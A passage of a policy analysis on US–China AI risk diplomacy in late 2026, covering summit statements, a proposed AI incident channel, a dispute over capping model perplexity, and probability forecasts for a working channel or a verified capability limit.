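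### The military memorandum

After listing the eight numbered results, China's foreign ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Their working group on the subject met for the fourth time on 2–3 November, in Washington. If the October 2020 session was the first, the group has met about once every two years. Chen Xi, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that officers had discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation, according to Global Times (2026). Global Times also reported that the American defence secretary and the commander of US forces in the Pacific might soon visit China.

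According to a 15 November summary in the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing talks on the memorandum, and that both sides were trying to finish in time for Shenzhen. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what followed, since neither government appears to have announced a signing at Shenzhen or afterwards. If the report is right, this would be a change from most earlier talks between the two militaries, in which the reluctance came mainly from Beijing.

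Two months is a short delay compared with the 17 months that the 2014 memoranda took. It is less clear what a new text would add, since the two militaries already have a telephone link and rules for encounters. When these arrangements failed, it was usually because Chinese officials would not take a call or attend a meeting. Unlike another general promise to communicate, a memorandum that obliged a named office to answer within a set time, without waiting for leaders to agree on a position, would address that problem.

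### Shenzhen and Bessent's account

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". On AI, it reports no joint agreement, only a call by Xi for more coordination against safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or the November dialogue.

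Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed on guardrails. Both reports can be true if the leaders agreed on the general idea of guardrails but had not yet specified any.

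The most specific claim came a day later. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives two versions of the understanding in Bessent's own words:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
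- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are very different commitments. Warships already carry guns that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval, because a person would react too slowly. A rule about any military decision would cover those guns, while a rule about launching major operations would forbid almost nothing that either military does now, since generals and presidents order those operations. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards but did not describe them.

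Under the definitions used for the earlier cases, a ban on autonomous attacks would be an arms limit, and compliance would be very hard to verify. Outsiders can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot see whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched it happen.

No written statement released after the talks included the understanding. That does not prove Bessent invented or inflated it, since in May only the Chinese side recorded an agreement on an AI dialogue, and four months later both governments put one in writing. But the narrower statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate before Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024. It is hard to believe the two governments settled a broader one, covering all major military action, in a single afternoon. The presidents probably voiced a principle that both found easy to accept, which Bessent then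 reported as an agreement.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks after a three-way meeting in Shenzhen, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). This had no precedent in the record. If the nuclear part commits China to giving notice of missile launches, it is a bigger step than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, because Washington has sought such notices for more than a decade. If it only restates a principle, it is the same kind of step as the 2024 nuclear statement.

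### Chips, copied models and a January deadline

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi had made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, but he hosted Trump anyway. According to Bessent, Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and they have ordered few because China is building its own.

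Chinese commentators had expected this. In July many predicted tighter American controls and argued that these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). They also thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. American officials give the opposite account. Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. A government that sees its rival's interest in safety talks as a sign of weakness has little reason to make concessions.

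Accusations of copying worsened the dispute. The Next Web reported that on 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training their models on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended the practice in July talks as a standard technique. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the September agenda, alongside the risks posed by AI models. Having the same delegations discuss both subjects makes it harder to talk frankly about accidents, because a Chinese engineer's question about how an American model failed can look like an attempt to copy it.

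The two governments are also building rival institutions. Roytburg writes that in July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. The Busan deal lasted a year, but the September extension added only two months. In a repeated game, such a short horizon makes cooperation harder to sustain. But the leaders may simply have wanted to save a longer renewal for the APEC summit in Shenzhen or the G20 summit that Trump is due to host in Miami in mid-December, since the extension carried the truce past both.

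They did not use it at Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reported that the two sides had agreed to maintain the truce, but Reuters, whose account is more reliable, wrote that its fate would appear to fall to the Miami meeting. Final approval of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods would also appear to fall to Miami. Bessent said he was approaching that meeting with "a very realistic point of view". The truce expires about four weeks after it, with Christmas in between. Analysts told CNA after Shenzhen that shifting politics in Washington were also a threat to the calm.

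### The three tests

| Understanding | Signature test | Operation test | Downturn test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Passed, in parallel statements | Unclear: one session in September, none announced since | Not yet possible |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Passed as a promise to set one up | Not passed: no known staff, threshold or message | Not yet possible |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Not passed: only Bessent has described it | Not passed | Not yet possible |
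| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Not passed: promised, apparently unsigned | Not passed | Not yet possible |

The two passes on signature are generous, because the presidents signed no joint text on AI and each government published its own list. But Barack Obama and Xi handled the 2015 promise on commercial hacking the same way, and the base rates include that promise as signed, so the AI understandings have to be treated the same way for consistency. A stricter coder could mark the incident channel as unsigned, arguing that a promise to set up a channel is not an agreement on how it will work.

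The dialogue's single session is also hard to score. It took place days before the two governments announced the dialogue, so strictly speaking, neither government has yet carried out the September agreement. The Geneva talks also had only one session, and they are not counted as operating in the base rates.

If the truce ended now, its row in the table of lulls would therefore look like the row for 2023–24, with a doubtful yes for signing a measure and a doubtful no for starting one. The chip rules of 16 November were a serious irritant but do not count as a downturn, because Xi received Trump three days later and American and Chinese naval officers held their annual safety talks in Shanghai that same week.

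## Signposts and forecasts for AI risk agreements

Washington and Beijing have promised each other a channel for AI incidents, but neither government has reported sending a message through it. Of the 19 risk-reduction measures that Washington signed with Moscow or Beijing, 13 clearly started operating. But those measures dealt with missiles, ships and telephone lines, and AI differs from them in ways that should change a forecast, especially one about limits.

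### How far the old cases transfer

Software is hard to count or inspect. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that governments limited in 1922. The number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what the model can do. A research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same as one that did not. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers. This is a serious problem for a cap, but less of one for an incident channel, because each side can tell whether the other has answered, though not what it has kept quiet.

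Private firms also hold most of the knowledge. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), calls the leading developers the world's foremost experts on their own products and wants Washington to draw on their expertise in the talks, while allowing for their commercial interests. The nearest precedent is the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, for which a security company provided the best public evidence of compliance. AI companies can also affect diplomacy directly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems, but included no Chinese institution and refused a Chinese think tank's request. MacCarthy and Schonander see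 the announcement as the turning point that restarted official talks.

Leicht and Singer (2026) also warn, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that AI capability changes within months and most governments can't keep up. The 1988 agreement on launch notices still works partly because a ballistic missile test in 2026 looks much like one in 1988. A list of reportable AI incidents could be out of date before negotiators finished it. India and Pakistan had this problem on a smaller scale. Their 2005 agreement on missile tests left out cruise missiles, and in 2022 a stray Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan. An AI channel therefore needs a broad trigger and officials who can revise it. Godek and Elmgren allow for revision by having the two governments develop shared definitions and review each incident together afterwards.

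Finally, each side fears that an agreement would lock in the other's lead. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, told a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). R Street worries instead that other countries would use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. SALT I came when the two arsenals were roughly equal, and Bonin's study of nuclear rivals found that balance was close to a necessary condition for arms control. Washington and Beijing are competing over something neither can measure well, so each can believe that a freeze would favour the other.

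A notification rule doesn't lock any country into its current position in the AI race, so the record of hotlines and notification agreements is a useful guide to how an AI incident channel would fare, though with moderately less certainty. The record of arms limits is a poor guide for AI, because the successful limits covered things that satellites could count.

### A yardstick that two American companies dispute

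An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how hard it would be to choose what to limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a measure called perplexity for such limits.

A language model predicts text one piece at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, its average loss is

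L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a model gave the four correct pieces of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.2, as if the model had been choosing each time among about three equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

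Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and explained why loss makes a poor limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. Kaplan argued that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would give them time to find better ways to train models.

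OpenAI's models support the point about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

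Companies could also game a perplexity cap. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe how a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it might be extremely capable. Inspectors would catch that trick at once, but catching subtler ones could mean reading the company's training code and data. Larsen and colleagues, like Kaplan, expect companies to keep finding better training methods under a cap. They warn that companies would store these up, so progress could jump once the cap ended or someone stole the methods. They still favour the cap as a first standard that companies could later improve.

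SALT I had a similar flaw. It capped launchers because satellites could count them, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A cap on pretraining would probably shift effort into reinforcement learning in the same way. But the United States could count Soviet launchers without Soviet help. To measure a Chinese model's perplexity, American inspectors would need access to the model and an agreed test text, and they might need the training code to rule out cheating. Chinese inspectors would need the same from American companies. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily write a shared test for the leading companies, which is plausible within one country. Inspections between rivals, though, would expose far more than either government is likely to accept.

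### Talking, signing and bargaining

Most analysts of the US–China talks don't expect a cap soon. They disagree about what to seek in the meantime and about whether to use trade pressure to get it.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September plans should be judged as confidence-building measures. They have no enforcement or verification, and they don't restrain either country's innovation. They are meant to make each side more transparent to the other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan thinks both governments have reasons to want this, particularly because AI could enter decisions about nuclear weapons, though Beijing also treats AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. The category is right, but it includes both the dormant 1973 pledge to consult and the naval agreement that worked.

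In a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the American and Chinese governments act without negotiating. Specialists from both would exchange methods for testing and controlling models, but would not discuss export controls, open-source models or Chinese access to American systems. Each government would take the steps it thought sensible without waiting for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, arguing that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce a policy each already intended to follow.

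That approach avoids the fear that an agreement would lock in one side's lead, because nobody gives anything up. But the 2024 statement is a discouraging model because it assigned officials no tasks. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal that both governments pair senior officials with engineers is stronger. They fault the 2024 Geneva meeting for its mismatched delegations.

Several researchers want something slightly more formal. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular talks in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal for a light but formal mechanism for notices, which it considers relatively achievable. Godek and Elmgren would model a standing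 dialogue on the 1998 maritime agreement, with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups. That agreement has lasted 28 years, but Beijing has repeatedly suspended it. A dialogue modelled on it would probably stop in the same circumstances unless a separate duty office kept working between meetings.

Chinese experts have made overlapping proposals. According to the newsletter AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that each side makes itself less secure by seeking safety through technological advantage, and wants a reciprocal exchange on incident reporting and testing methods. On a visit to China shortly before the May summit, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren made the American case about the danger of losing control of AI (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). The overlap makes a channel easier to agree on, although academics who take part in such exchanges are probably more cooperative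 than the officials who would run the channel.

R Street accepts dialogue and crisis channels but warns against signing anything, citing two precedents. Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s and built freely after the other powers had planned their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. Both are good arguments against an AI cap that nobody can check, but they don't apply to a notification rule, which limits no one's weapons or research. The Moscow hotline, which R Street praises, began with a signed memorandum. Japan also had to give two years' notice before leaving the 1922 treaty, so the other powers had some warning.

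In *AI Safety*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington days before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little from the meeting. Kevin Allison predicted at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for talks, arguing that Beijing's main concern is protecting the Party. Elly Rostoum saw little appetite for cooperation and thought the cyber deal of the 2010s was largely gone. Emily Otto was more hopeful, reasoning that neither government wants an AI system it cannot control. The summit produced a dialogue and a promise of a channel, which was close to Allison's forecast.

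Some sceptics go further. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American defence institute, applies Colin Gray's thinking to AI and concludes that technology races are about politics. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) add that China distrusts arms control and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. These are stronger reasons to expect no cap on AI than to expect no communication channel, because China has kept some practical arrangements going for decades, with interruptions.

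In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that Beijing will not accept any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and use that threat to get a deal that slows both countries. The best precedent for such pressure is the 2015 hacking promise, which Beijing made when American sanctions looked close. It restrained hacking for about three years at most, so pressure may be better at getting an agreement than at making it last. Pressure also works only while the other side needs what Washington can withhold, and Chinese companies are already ordering few of the American chips they can get.

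Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues the opposite, that the talks need protection from the rest of the economic contest. An account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Goldstein and Salib may be right that Beijing would need a strong reason to sign a cap, but Thorbecke has the better case on an incident channel. Moscow delayed the first hotline by tying it to general disarmament, and later refused to discuss crisis centres outside the talks on strategic weapons. American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and forecasts something in between. Beijing may therefore doubt both American threats and offers.

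### Signposts for a working channel

To update a forecast when a signpost appears, forecasters can convert the probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 40 per cent is odds of 0.67. If the signpost is three times as likely to appear before a success as before a failure, its appearance triples the odds to 2, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

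The historical record gives a rough factor for one signpost, whether a measure has an office, a dedicated line or a scheduled meeting. Twelve of the 13 measures that clearly started had at least one of these. The exception, the 2014 encounter rules, relied on existing maritime talks. At least two of the six that did not clearly start had something similar. The launch memorandum of 2000 relied on a planned centre in Moscow, and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities set up a joint commission. Dividing 12/13 by 2/6 gives 2.8, but the factor falls to 1.8 if one more of the six counts, so 2 is a safer figure. The other factors in the table are judgements.

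| Signpost | Past case | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| A joint text on what each side must report and how soon | The 1988 launch notices had one; the 2024 nuclear statement did not | 2 |
| A named office or duty officer in each capital | The risk reduction centres opened within seven months of signature | 2 |
| An announced test message | Operators have tested the Moscow hotline daily since 1963 | 10 or more |
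| Two technical sessions within six months | Two rounds of naval talks produced the 1972 agreement; Geneva had no second round | 1.5 |
| An AI accident that frightens both governments | The Cuban crisis preceded the first hotline | 2 |
| Another summit statement repeating the promise | Presidents backed the joint warning centre twice, and it never opened | 1 |
| No technical session by the end of June 2027 | The Geneva talks lapsed | 0.5 |
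| Either side makes the channel depend on chips or tariffs | Moscow tied the first hotline to general disarmament | 0.5 |
| The truce lapses without a replacement | The early 2020 lull ended in weeks and produced no measure | 0.6 |

A written agreement should raise a forecast less than its news coverage would suggest, because governments have signed agreements that nobody carried out. A test message is far stronger evidence, because both sides need staff, equipment and a format to exchange one, and putting those in place is most of the work. A scare should raise a forecast only if both governments draw the same lesson from it. If an American model attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might see it as sabotage and retaliate.

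### Signposts for lasting through a quarrel

Different events bear on whether a working channel will last, and a forecaster should look at them only once it has started.

| Signpost | Past case | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers can answer without political approval | The risk reduction centres don't wait for ministers; Chinese officers stayed silent for hours after the 2001 collision | 2 |
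| A side reports its own accident before the other finds it | Moscow kept its 1983 false alarm secret for years | 2 |
| A technical meeting goes ahead just after new sanctions | Naval officers met in Shanghai in the week of the April 2025 tariffs | 1.5 |
| Officials use the channel to settle a dispute during a quarrel | The US Navy complained through the 1972 agreement after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner | 3 |
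| The agreement has no end date and stands apart from the trade truce | Launch notices outlasted New START | 1.5 |
| One side leaves a message unanswered in calm times | Washington and Beijing left the defence telephone link unused during the 2009 Impeccable incident | 0.3 |

Use of an AI channel during a quarrel gets the largest factor because it tests what is being forecast on a smaller scale. The meeting after new sanctions gets a smaller factor because Beijing has treated tariffs and Taiwan differently, so a channel that survived a fight over chips could still close in a dispute over Taiwan.

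Forecasters shouldn't multiply every factor in a table, because some may reflect the same decision. For example, a government that names a duty officer will often publish a procedure at the same time. In that case, it is better to use only the larger factor.

### An incident channel by the end of 2028

For this forecast, the channel counts as operating if, by 31 December 2028, both governments have named who answers it and exchanged at least one test or real message, according to an official statement or credible news report. The starting probability is 68 per cent (odds of 2.17 to 1), because 13 of 19 signed measures clearly started.

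| Adjustment | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 2.17 | 68% |
| The two governments have promised a channel but published no rules for it | 0.5 | 1.08 | 52% |
| Neither has named an office, and the November session apparently did not happen | 0.7 | 0.76 | 43% |
| Companies hold the information, and a notice could reveal what a model can do | 0.7 | 0.53 | 35% |
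| AI accidents in 2026 alarmed people in both countries | 1.5 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Relations may sour before the channel opens | 0.8 | 0.64 | 39% |

That gives about 40 per cent. The forecast depends heavily on two of the judgements. Without the reduction for having only a promise, it would be 56 per cent, and without the increase for the accidents, it would be 30 per cent. Time is not a large obstacle. The defence telephone link with China was first used about six months after the agreement in principle, and the risk reduction centres took 29 months from the 1985 summit. The AI channel has 27 months from the September promise.

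### The same channel in a downturn

The channel can pass this test only if it starts, a downturn follows, and officials keep using it. Earlier US–China lulls offer a way to estimate the chance of a downturn. The four that have ended lasted about 5.5 years in total, and three of them gave way directly to sharply worse relations, which is a rate of 3/5.5, or 0.55 downturns a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of a downturn before the end of 2028 is about 68 per cent. If the channel opened at the end of 2027, the chance of a downturn in the remaining year would be 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42 per cent.

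Twelve of the 13 measures that clearly started have since met a downturn in relations. Six held, four were interrupted, one went dormant and one failed. All six that held were with Moscow. Of the five with Beijing, four were interrupted and one failed. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 50 per cent chance of holding based on all twelve cases and 14 per cent based on the Chinese ones. A forecast of 20 per cent stays close to the Chinese record and allows a little for the chance that the next dispute is over tariffs, which have disrupted talks less than Taiwan has. Half or slightly more of the remaining 80 per cent would probably be interruptions, with the channel reopening later.

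| Position at the end of 2028 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The channel has never operated | 1 − 0.40 | 60% |
| It operates but has not met a downturn | 0.40 × 0.58 | 23% |
| It has worked throughout a downturn | 0.40 × 0.42 × 0.2 | 3% |
| It went quiet in a downturn and has reopened or will | 0.40 × 0.42 × 0.5 | 8% |
| It failed in a downturn | 0.40 × 0.42 × 0.3 | 5% |

The 3 per cent estimate is low mainly because three things would have to happen within two years. The 20 per cent estimate is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the channel in a crisis, and the signposts could raise it. If duty officers could answer without political approval, it would rise to about 33 per cent. If officials then used the channel to settle a dispute during a minor quarrel, it would reach 60 per cent.

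### A verified limit on capability

This forecast covers a US–China agreement that caps how capable AI systems may become, or how much developers may spend on training them, and includes an agreed way to check compliance. Four of the six US–Soviet and US–Russian lulls produced a bilateral arms limit that each side could check. None of the four completed US–China lulls did. The 2015 hacking promise does not count because it had no procedure for deciding whether either side had broken it. From the US–China record, the rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17 per cent, that another lull would produce a checkable limit, which is odds of 0.2.

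The starting odds of 0.2 should be multiplied by 0.3 because the governments have opened no talks on a limit and Donald Trump has publicly rejected outside control of the technology. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, longer than the time left before 2029. Another factor of 0.3 is justified because there is no agreed unit, and no way to check it without exposing each side's models. A factor of 1.5 seems fair because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, and companies are now comparing measures. The odds come to 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.027, or roughly 3 per cent.

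That figure could be too low if an accident quickly changed both governments' minds. A cap on data centre size would be easier to check than a cap on perplexity, and it would get around part of the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. A signpost for such a change would be companies in both countries reporting an agreed measure to their own governments, since neither government could offer a limit in a unit it did not already track.

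### What prediction platforms say

No prediction platform or expert survey appears to have published a probability that the incident channel will operate or that it will survive a downturn. The closest match is a Metaculus forecast on the limit, in which 49 forecasters in early June 2026 gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The question's title did not include verification. If one in three such agreements came with an agreed way to check compliance, the chance of a verified limit would be 3 per cent, about the same as the estimate from the historical cases. But the forecast predates the September summit and the companies' debate on perplexity.

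Older questions about broader events produced higher forecasts. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 per cent chance that the US and China would sign such a treaty by 2030, though the figure has also stood at 26 per cent. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 19 per cent chance that both would be party to one by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. A treaty that only monitors AI would count, and a large multilateral convention might too, so these figures are consistent with a low forecast for a verified cap between the two rivals.
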